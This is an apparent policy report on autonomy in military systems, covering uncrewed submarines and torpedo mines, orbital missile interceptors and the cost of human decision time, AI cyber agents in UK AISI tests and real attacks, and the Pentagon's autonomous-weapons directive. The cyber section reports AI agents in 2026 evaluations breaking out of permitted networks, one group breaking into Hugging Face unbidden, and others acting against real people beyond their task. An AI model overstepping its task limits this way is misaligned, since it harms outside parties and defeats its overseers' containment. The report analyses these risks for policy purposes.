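Boeing's Orca, built for the US Navy, is about 26 metres long with its payload section. Its forerunner, Echo Voyager, has a stated range of about 12,000 kilometres, which would take three months at three knots. While the vessel is submerged, software has to hold its depth, avoid ships and the seabed, manage the batteries and deal with faults, because nobody on shore can. But the diesel generator that recharges Orca's batteries needs air, so the vessel has to come up every few days, when it can also raise an antenna and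 contact its operators by satellite.

Ghost Shark is a large uncrewed submarine that Anduril makes for Australia, which is spending A$1.7 billion on a fleet of them. *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Luck, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 government statement that Australia's uncrewed vessels can carry payloads such as sea mines, supply caches and aerial drones. *Ghost Shark Extra-Large Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles' Payload Bay Seen For First Time* (Newdick, 2026) describes the same three uses for Ghost Shark. A day later, a video showed Ghost Shark launching drones from a set of 12 tubes and raising two masts, according to *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026).

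In both submarines, the part that navigates acts alone for weeks and is unarmed. Whether a person chooses the target depends on the payload. Luck notes that Ghost Shark's drones belong to the Altius family, the drones that Anduril's chief executive described as waiting for an operator's decision before they strike. An Altius can use radio once it is in the air, so an operator can still make that decision even if the submarine has been silent for a week, but cannot do so with a mine.

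Long periods without contact also give navies a reason to want more general software. Nobody can write a rule in advance for every tangled net, failed pump or approaching fishing boat, so a submarine with only fixed responses will sometimes have to abandon its mission. A more general planning system might cope better, but it would bring the submarine closer to what a combination ban forbids. A navy could reduce the danger by letting the planning system handle routes and faults, and leaving weapon release to separate, simple software that the planning system cannot alter.

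### Mines that release a torpedo

The clearest case of an undersea weapon that chooses its own target is the US Navy's CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", which entered service in 1979. It was a capsule moored in deep water with a homing torpedo inside. Its sensors listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. When the electronics classified a sound as a submarine within range, the capsule released the torpedo, which found the target with its own sonar. The Navy has retired CAPTOR and plans a successor called Hammerhead, which it wants Orca to lay.

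People decide where to lay a CAPTOR mine, when to arm it and what kind of vessel it should attack. They don't choose the particular submarine, and may not learn of the attack until afterwards. Like a Harpy sent to search for radars, a CAPTOR would break an autonomy ban but not a combination ban. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover mines.

A mine that attacks only deep-diving submarines poses little danger to civilians, because hardly any travel in them. But that limit doesn't exclude submarines that belong to neutral countries or carry nuclear missiles, and if the mine sank one, its owner could hardly excuse the sinking as unintended. A mine that stays armed for 90 days would also remain dangerous for 80 days after a ceasefire signed on day 10, unless someone could switch it off.

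Navies have less autonomous ways to guard a stretch of sea. Near harbours, they have long used mines wired to a control post on shore, where a person decides when to fire. Farther out, the United States spent much of the Cold War listening for Soviet submarines through seabed microphones cabled to land. It sent aircraft to investigate the sounds they picked up, and people chose every target. This method works only where aircraft can fly and cables can survive. Neither is possible in an enemy's home waters, so CAPTOR's autonomy is hardest to replace there.

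### Delay, contact gaps and speed in orbit

Radio delay is too short to keep a person from making decisions for a satellite in geostationary orbit or one 500 kilometres overhead. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, at a height of about 35,800 kilometres. Radio travels at 300,000 kilometres a second, so a command reaches it in about 0.12 seconds. A command reaches the lower satellite in about two thousandths of a second.

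An operator who depends on a single ground station could wait hours to send an order to a satellite in low orbit. A satellite at 500 kilometres circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and is within range of the station for 12 minutes at most, and on many orbits not at all. These gaps come from a shortage of equipment, which a government can fix by building more ground stations or by passing signals through other satellites. A relay in geostationary orbit adds roughly a quarter of a second to the signal's travel time.

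The speed of objects in orbit mostly limits people's ability to steer them. Two objects in low orbit can approach each other head-on at about 15 kilometres a second. In the quarter of a second a person needs to react, the gap shrinks by nearly 4 kilometres, so only onboard guidance can cause or avoid a collision in the final moments. But satellites follow predictable paths, so an attacker can calculate an encounter hours or days ahead. An officer may therefore have a whole day to decide whether to attack.

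Defenders get no such advance warning of when a missile will launch, and they have only a few minutes to hit it while its engines are burning.

### The plan for interceptors in orbit

Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence programme, includes satellites that would carry interceptors and fire them at missiles during the boost phase, when the engines are still burning. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) describes how one set of satellites detects the launch and sends out the missile's path, and almost at once an interceptor in orbit receives an order to fire. The interceptor destroys the missile by ramming it. An early hit matters because a missile that finishes its burn can release several warheads, along with decoys that are hard to tell from them.

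No such system is in service, and the Pentagon has published no design for one. The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026) reports that the US Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to 12 companies for parts of it and aims to hold a first test in 2028. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests of Golden Dome, in 2026, covered command software and the links between sensors and weapons.

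China may be ahead of the United States in testing weapons in orbit. In late October 2026 its satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile towards a missile launched from Earth, according to three people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit the missile, and it may not have been meant to. *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander* (Altman, 2026) reports remarks by the US commander in the Pacific that leave open whether the missile was a target or only cover for the test. *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) reports that the United States disclosed in September that it has weapons in orbit, though officials have not described them.

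### What half a minute of human judgement costs

The boost phase lasts three to five minutes, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), but solid-fuelled missiles burn out faster. In a technical supplement, the American Physical Society (APS, 2025) models burn times of 289 seconds for North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and 170 seconds for its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18.

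Defenders can use only part of the missile's burn to intercept it. In its main report, APS (2025) estimates that sensor data is not good enough to aim an interceptor until 45 seconds after launch for a solid-fuelled missile and 65 seconds for a liquid-fuelled one, partly because clouds hide the first part of the climb. The interceptor must also arrive before the missile is fast enough to reach its target. To protect Boston, it must hit the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 within 145 seconds of launch and the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 within about 260. That leaves at most 100 seconds to reach the first missile and 195 to reach the second, minus any time a person takes to decide.

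A government can make up for the lost time by deploying more satellites. An interceptor can reach targets within a radius equal to its speed multiplied by its flight time, so the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the flight time. The table shows the number needed for each missile, compared with a system that fires automatically.

| Time for a human decision | Solid-fuelled missile: flight time left | Interceptors needed | Liquid-fuelled missile: flight time left | Interceptors needed |
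|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 s | 1× | 195 s | 1× |
| 30 seconds | 70 s | 2× | 165 s | 1.4× |
| 60 seconds | 40 s | 6× | 135 s | 2.1× |
| 90 seconds | 10 s | 100× | 105 s | 3.4× |

This simple calculation is too favourable to the defence because it assumes that interceptors reach full speed immediately. Even with that assumption, giving an officer a minute and a half to decide is wholly unrealistic against solid-fuelled missiles, though half a minute is possible if expensive.

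Estimates of the system's size depend heavily on how much time they allow. In *The "Golden Dome"*, Lamb (2026) allows 30 seconds to assess the launch and finds that the United States would need 4,000 interceptors to counter one solid-fuelled missile and 40,000 to counter ten. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) puts the cost of a full national missile defence at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. It assumed only 7,800 satellites for ten missiles, at a cost of $720 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) infer that CBO assumed interceptors would leave about 15 seconds after the missile launch. If so, and if both studies assumed similar missiles, the difference in timing alone would account for a factor of about three in the fivefold gap between the two estimates.

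Giving an officer 30 seconds on top of the 15 that CBO assumes would cut the interceptors' flight time against the Hwasong-18 from 130 seconds to 100. That would require about 70 per cent more satellites, which would cost roughly $500 billion at CBO's prices. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has told Congress that the Pentagon will not build the interceptors if they are not affordable. This gives the programme a strong reason to remove the officer.

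Removing the officer creates risks of its own. Stein and colleagues point out that a 15-second release leaves practically no time for a decision, and that the system might fire at a peaceful space launch or a research rocket. In 1995, Russian warning radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible American missile, and Russia's leaders had several minutes to wait and see that it was harmless. Even a successful intercept can do damage, because a warhead may survive the destruction of its booster and fall short, perhaps on a country outside the war.

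An enemy can shorten the time further. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that the Soviet Union could build missiles that burn for only 100 seconds. If sensors still needed 45 seconds, the interceptor would have 55 seconds to arrive, and a 30-second decision would use more than half of that.

The United States could instead attack warheads after the boost phase, as its existing ground-based system does. APS says that this middle part of a flight from North Korea lasts 20 to 30 minutes, so physics does not rule out a human decision in missile defence. Decoys are a serious problem, however, because in empty space a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and APS considers this problem unsolved. The Pentagon wants to strike during the boost phase because the target is easiest to recognise then, although those few minutes are when a human decision is hardest to fit in.

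### Substitutes for a live link

| Substitute | Does a person still choose the target? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relay buoys and masts | Yes, if the target stays within reach | The submarine may reveal itself or arrive too late |
| Relay satellites | Yes, except where seconds count | More satellites, which an enemy can attack |
| Limits on area, time and target type | No, only a kind of target in a place | Wrong targets, and changes that nobody foresaw |
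| Abort when contact is lost | Yes | Missed attacks, which an enemy can cause by cutting the link |

An uncrewed submarine often has time to ask its operators before it attacks. If it detects a ship while at 200 metres and rises at half a metre a second, it reaches the surface in under seven minutes. If an answer takes another three, a ship moving at 15 knots has gone less than 5 kilometres in total, well within the range of a large torpedo. A buoy on a long cable would let the submarine stay deep while it communicates. It could also use seabed stations cabled to shore, which the American and Russian navies have apparently installed in areas their submarines often use, according to Fandom's *Communication with submarines*. The submarine takes a risk each time it transmits, and sometimes it will lose the target. A navy that accepted the risk and the lost targets could keep people in charge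 of most torpedo attacks.

Limits set in advance are much cheaper and need no link, so mines depend on them. The Hague Convention of 1907 banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control, and required torpedoes to become harmless if they missed. A modern mine could have a built-in expiry date or need a regular signal to stay armed. A shore station could cancel an attack order to a shallow submarine without exposing the submarine, because receiving a signal does not reveal the receiver. A deep mine would need an acoustic signal from somewhere closer.

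During a crisis, a commander could set orbital interceptors to fire automatically in one region for a few hours, except at launches that other governments have announced. This would be like a captain putting a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, but with far more at stake. An enemy could exploit the exception by announcing an attack as a satellite launch.

A weapon that aborts by default when it loses contact leaves the decision to attack with people. US policy requires something close to this of semi-autonomous weapons, which must not pick new targets while out of contact. The rule makes no sense for a deep mine, which is normally out of contact and so would never fire. It suits an armed uncrewed submarine better, since the submarine can keep its weapons locked and continue watching until it next connects to a satellite.

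The rule could also apply after an interceptor is fired, because it may take more than a minute to reach its target and radio works throughout the flight. The system could fire automatically as soon as it knew where to aim, then steer the interceptor away unless an officer confirmed the attack. In the Hwasong-18 example, the officer would have over a minute if the interceptor came from the edge of its range, and would see a better track of the missile than the software had when it fired. This would not require a larger constellation. However, each false alarm would waste an interceptor worth tens of millions of dollars and open a temporary gap in the defence, and other countries might mistake the firing for an attack. The link to the officer would also have to survive the first minutes of a nuclear war. If commanders doubted that it would, they could let the interceptor carry on unless someone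 stopped it, but a broken link would then leave the decision to the software.

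## Cyber attack and defence by AI agents

For cyber operations, armed forces want the kind of AI that tool-only limits are meant to restrict. A drone that follows a lorry or a gun that shoots down missiles runs on narrow software, but the most capable AI hackers are general-purpose models that work as agents, often for hours after a person has given them a goal.

Attackers and people who look for flaws in software gain a great deal from AI agents. The case for using agents to stop an attack in progress is weaker. People have the least time to act then, but the most urgent step is usually to disconnect a machine, which simple software can do.

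### Why networks call for general ability

Malicious software was spreading faster than people could respond long before AI agents existed. In January 2003, the Slammer worm's infections initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and it reached about 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so nobody could steer the worm once it was inside, and its makers specified in advance exactly which equipment to sabotage. It spread to many thousands of other computers without sabotaging their machinery. Like a mine that attacks only submarines, Stuxnet would violate an autonomy ban but not a combination ban.

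Both worms depended on people who had studied the target or the weakness beforehand. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has to read documents, work out which machines matter, write software, and change its approach when something fails. The same abilities make a model a good programmer and researcher, so a developer can't easily build a model that is good only at hacking.

OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", assumes this kind of independence. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Such a model is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence on Aguirre's tests, so his strictest rules would apply to it. An autonomy ban would let a person ask the model for advice at each step but not let the model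 run the attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't settle whether a model may run such an attack, because it excludes cyber systems.

### The Zero Energy tests

The best public measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that an OpenAI model was the second to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations. AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, gives results from the hardest, called Zero Energy.

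Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it and, unlike in its earlier tests, left no weak route for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

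| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports these times and costs. The five-hour run in the headline was the fastest and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of 12 is a strong result, but the sample is small. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of a perfect score.

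The conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly what an attacker with an existing foothold would have. The network had automatic security controls but no security team watching it, so the test could not measure whether the models would escape notice. It was also smaller than most company networks, which left less to search but fewer ways in. AISI nonetheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a pass does not show how much harder a network the models could have beaten.

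A second tester, Irregular, found a similar jump. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built around real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still failed on more than 60 per cent of the challenges.

The low cost may matter more to an army than the speed. At $168 an attempt, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts on networks like Zero Energy. A state with few skilled hackers now has to choose among targets, but at that price it could try to attack nearly all of them.

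### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers use software that lets a model run an attack as an agent. Most of this software was made for security teams to test their own defences, but criminals pair it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The agents are faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working unaided.

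An attacker can defeat a fairly good defence just by being thorough. If each way into a network has only a 1 per cent chance of working, a person who tries five will probably fail, but an agent that tries 100 has a 63 per cent chance of getting in.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting nothing new, and that nearly everything it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". The agents are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though later ones may be stealthier. The best argument against rushing to put defensive agents in charge of networks is that removing forgotten passwords and installing updates would have prevented most of these attacks.

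The argument has two weaknesses. First, organisations have known about good practice for decades but often haven't followed it. Slammer, for example, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier. Second, the NCSC was describing attacks by agents that mostly ran on cheap models. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, yet GPT-6.2 Astra got in every time. A week after its November post, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Good practice will probably keep stopping most attacks for a while, but be less reliable against the best models.

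On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations around the world, including governments and police forces, since at least October. The bureau did not name any victims or announce any arrests. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators.

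The FBI's warning centres on ARTEX, a free tool for testing defences that attackers began to abuse within weeks of its release in July. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the tool automates the work from scouting a network to stealing data, but people still pick the targets and supervise. The website GitHub stopped hosting ARTEX on 8 October, but the tool kept spreading. A count between June and late November found 8,427 of its control pages visible on the internet, and 90 per cent of them first appeared after 8 October. Some of these pages belong to researchers.

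The people behind these attacks choose the victim and leave nearly everything after that to an AI agent. A drone pilot who uses target lock also chooses the target, but the drone then only has to fly itself for a few seconds. The hacker's agent makes hundreds of choices about how to proceed, and its operator may understand few of them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that skill at organising AI's work now identifies the most dangerous users better than technical skill does.

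States have an obvious interest in such agents, but there is little public evidence about their use. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical British infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that states were linked to about three-quarters of them. These figures include attacks of all kinds and predate the autumn wave. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX.

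### Seventeen minutes inside a network

Supporters of autonomous defence argue that attacks now move too fast for people to approve each response. An intrusion can be timed in five stages: entry, spread, detection, a human decision, and containment (stopping the intruder from going further). Security companies have measured most of these stages, but in different incidents.

Attackers can now exploit a flaw very soon after it becomes known. The security company CrowdStrike examined flaws that attackers had exploited and for which someone had published working attack code. In 91 per cent of these cases the attacks came within 48 hours, and the fastest came within 35 minutes (Cerrudo, 2026, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*). The figures leave out flaws that nobody attacked, so they do not mean that every new flaw is attacked within two days.

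CrowdStrike also timed how one AI agent spread inside the network of an Argentine healthcare organisation. The network's controls blocked the agent's first attempt. The agent changed tactics 29 seconds later, and 17 minutes after that it had stolen login data from the server that controls access to the network. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the attacker behind the agent compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations. A CrowdStrike executive said the company had tracked 26 attackers of this kind in 30 days, according to *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026). CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress their speed. It could observe these agents only because the attackers had left their own systems exposed, and more careful attackers may behave differently.

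Detection is usually far slower than any of this. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that intruders in its 2024 investigations went unnoticed in victims' networks for a median of 11 days. Nobody publishes comparable measurements of how long the human decision takes. CrowdStrike has long urged security teams to detect an intruder within one minute, understand the intrusion within ten, and expel the intruder within an hour.

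The Argentine case shows when a person can still act in time. Suppose the blocked attempt raises an alert after one minute, a person needs nine minutes to read it and decide, and software takes one more minute to disconnect the affected machine. The response then takes 11 minutes, or 31 if the officer is on call at home and first needs 20 minutes to wake up and log in.

| | Officer on duty | Officer on call at home | Automatic rule |
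|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's first attempt blocked | 0 min | 0 min | 0 min |
| Alert raised | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Decision made | 10 min | 30 min | 1 min |
| Machine disconnected | 11 min | 31 min | 2 min |
| Login data already stolen, at about 17 min? | No | Yes | No |

An officer on duty finishes about six minutes before the agent. If two alerts arrive together and the officer handles the false one first, the second machine stays connected until the 20th minute, by which time the data is gone. The argument for speed therefore holds for an organisation with few people awake or many alerts at once. But an organisation that needs 11 days to notice an intruder gains almost nothing by removing nine minutes of human thought, and should improve its detection first.

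Hardening a network through good practice also gives people more time to decide, as placing a radar further forward does in air defence. The agent in Argentina completed a single theft in 17 minutes, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra, probably a much better hacker, took a median of 15 hours to get through Zero Energy. The comparison is loose, because the second figure covers a whole attack. Still, a security team that noticed the intruder early could make dozens of careful decisions in 15 hours.

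Even where no person can decide in time, the actions in the table's automatic column don't require general ability. A rule that disconnects any machine after certain warning signs is ordinary software, much closer to a Phalanx gun than to GPT-6.2 Astra. General ability is useful afterwards, for finding out what the intruder did and which other machines it reached. An agent can do that by reading records and reporting to a person, without being able to change anything.

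### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

Defenders can also use AI to find and repair software flaws before an attack. DARPA ran a contest for this, the AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source software for the systems to find and repair. The systems combined language models with older methods of analysing code.

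According to DARPA, the AI systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They submitted repairs in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Because the contest banned human help, it tested the systems' own ability, but defenders don't need to follow that rule. A repair is a short piece of code that a programmer can read, test and reject before anyone installs it. A system that proposes repairs for a programmer to review is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, even if it worked alone for 45 minutes to produce them.

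The difficulty is the number of proposals. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in a month. Other projects are falling behind. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On those numbers, people had fixed about 4 per cent.

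Many of these maintainers are volunteers. If checking and repairing a flaw takes two hours, 4,866 flaws would take nearly 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. An agent that checked and repaired the flaws and installed the repairs itself would clear the backlog much sooner, which makes any rule requiring human approval harder to keep.

Installing repairs without human approval is also dangerous. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. That failure involved neither an AI agent nor an enemy, but a military network that installed every machine-written repair within an hour could suffer the same failure during a war. Prioritizing repairs would ease some of the pressure to skip approval, because attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. People could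 first review repairs for software exposed to the internet, and install each repair on a few machines before the rest.

### Acting on one's own network and on someone else's

Blocking an intruder affects mainly the defender's own machines, whereas breaking into the intruder's computer means acting on someone else's property, often in another country. Governments treat this difference as basic, but tool-only proposals hardly discuss it.

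Armed forces publish little about what their cyber units let software do without approval, but what is known suggests that they allow a lot on their own networks. Antivirus programs on military computers delete files without asking, as they do elsewhere. The Pentagon's comply-to-connect programme checks devices that join its networks and can cut off any that fail. The FBI now gives organisations similar advice, recommending automatic containment of AI-run attacks but a human signature on payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). That division makes sense because an administrator can reconnect a machine in minutes, whereas a bank may never recover a payment.

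The known rules put a senior official in charge of cyber operations abroad. In 2012 President Obama signed a secret directive, which the press published a year later. It required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to cause deaths, major damage or other serious consequences, and treated the defence of one's own network separately. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with a classified policy that reportedly let the defence secretary approve many more operations. This moved the decision down the chain of command, but a person still made it.

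Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* in 2014 that the agency was developing MonsterMind, a program that would block attacks from abroad and could strike back by itself. The agency declined to comment, and nobody has confirmed that the program could do this. Snowden objected that attackers often work through other people's computers, so a program that strikes back at once may hit a hospital whose computers the attacker is using.

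That objection has grown stronger, since an agent can attack through many other people's machines at once, and an enemy that knew a counter-attack was automatic could choose whom it hit. The need for speed is also a poor reason to strike back automatically. Once the defender has cut the intruder off, the emergency is mostly over, and an officer can spend hours finding out who was responsible. A counter-attack would be urgent only if blocking the attacker could not stop the damage.

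Governments can also act on large numbers of other people's computers while leaving the decision to a person. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malware, planted by hackers working for China, from about 4,200 computers in the United States. People had decided exactly what the software would do, judges had issued warrants for the operation, and the FBI had tested the deletion command beforehand.

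An attack on an enemy's network in wartime could follow the same pattern. Planners usually choose such targets days or months ahead, so a commander has time to approve the target and the intended damage. Further approval is harder once an agent is inside a network with no outside connection, because it can't report what it finds. The commander can still set limits in advance, as Stuxnet's makers did, but a general-purpose agent is much harder to confine than a worm built to attack only specific equipment.

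In several tests in 2026, AI agents reached real systems or people. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access to match an attacker's tools. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, and began to monitor runs as they happened. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during evaluations that summer.

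Organisations that specialise in the dangers of AI ran these tests, and they still failed to keep the agents inside the permitted network. A military unit under attack would probably watch its agents less closely. The boundary between one's own network and others' is therefore a sensible legal rule, but it is a weak technical barrier unless the network physically prevents agents from connecting to outside systems.

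An agent with wide powers over its own side's network is also a risk. To repair the network it needs access to most of it, so if it makes a mistake or an enemy takes control of it, it can do about as much harm as the intruder it was meant to stop. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If an attacker's agent crashes a stranger's server, the attacker loses one target and tries another, but a defender whose agent crashes the same server may have stopped a hospital or a headquarters from working. Chismon considers autonomous AI defences too immature to rely on, though the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also says that defenders can do much to prepare for them.

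### Rules, isolation and proofs

Defenders have at least three protections that need no AI agent on the live network. The simplest is a fixed automatic rule. In Argentina, such rules stopped the attacking agent's first attempt but let it try something else. A stricter rule would have disconnected the machine the agent was using, ending all attempts from that machine.

Strict rules cause false alarms. If a force has 10,000 computers and a rule wrongly disconnects one in 10,000 each day, the force loses one computer a day. That is a small nuisance for a clerk but a serious danger if the computer runs an air-defence radar. An enemy could also trigger the rule on purpose to make the force disconnect its own radar. Commanders can exempt a short list of vital machines and have a person watch them around the clock, so that scarce human attention goes where a wrong disconnection would do the most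 harm.

Isolating a network works however fast an attack moves, because it removes the attacker's path and requires no decision during the attack. Armies already keep their most secret networks off the internet, and they can divide other networks into sections so that a stolen password opens only one. But isolation makes networks less convenient to use and sometimes reduces military power. Ukraine's Delta system is useful because it joins drones, sensors and command posts in a single picture, and an army that divided such a system into sealed sections would lose part of that benefit. Isolation can also fail, as it did against Stuxnet.

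A machine-checked proof rules out whole classes of flaw. Programmers state precisely what a program must never do, such as read memory outside its own. Someone then writes a proof that the program cannot do it, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step. The proof covers all the inputs in its scope, including ones no attacker has thought of yet, whereas ordinary testing tries only a sample.

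Until recently, proofs took too much expert labour to be practical for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the properties false.

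Some of the proofs cover inputs only up to a set size, and a proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Proofs would also have prevented few of the attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn, because a forgotten key lets an intruder in even when the software works as designed. Proofs are likely to help most against models such as GPT-6.2 Astra that can find unknown flaws in well-run systems.

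An AI agent wrote these proofs, so this defence still depends on the kind of system that a combination ban would restrict. But the agent can work long before an attack, on a copy of the code, with no connection to a live network. Nobody has to trust the agent, because the checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, and people only have to read the statement being proved. An army could forbid agents on its operational networks and still use their proofs. A state that refused to build such agents at all would have to do without new proofs on this scale, get them from others, or find out whether a less independent model could write them.

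## US Directive 3000.09: autonomous weapons allowed through review

Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required review of autonomous weapons without prohibiting any. The United States has not adopted an autonomy ban or a combination ban for its weapons. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before full development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Some classes are exempt from these approvals, including automatic defences for bases and ships.

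The procedure gives developers a good reason to leave the choice of target to an operator, because a weapon designed that way skips the senior review. It is a much weaker check on a government that wants autonomous weapons, since the Pentagon's own leaders can waive the review or rewrite the policy. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive by early September. As of 6 December 2026, the Pentagon had not published a revised directive, and there was no public report that it had issued one.

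### Two reviews, six signatures

The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires every weapon it covers, semi-autonomous or autonomous, to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and the US government has said it keeps the word flexible on purpose.

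Every autonomous weapon needs the senior review unless an exemption applies. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs it too, even if its users normally approve each strike. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on the modes a weapon is "intended" to have, so a developer whose software could choose targets might avoid the review by not offering this as a mode.

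The first review comes before formal development, roughly when a programme stops trying out technology and starts building a product. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second-highest military officer) must approve. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps failures rare and their effects limited. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Lawyers must have done a preliminary review, and the developer must have plans to test the weapon realistically against an enemy who tries to defeat it.

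At the second review, before fielding, officials look at results instead of plans. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official as a signatory, and the other two officials sign again. By then the developer must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Training must be ready, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail.

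The directive sets no numerical pass mark. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. Even a perfect test record can leave doubt about a weapon's true error rate. A drone that makes no wrong attacks in 100 independent trials could still have an error rate of 3 per cent, since a drone with that rate would pass all 100 about one time in 20. At that rate, 1,000 launches would produce about 30 wrong attacks. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error.

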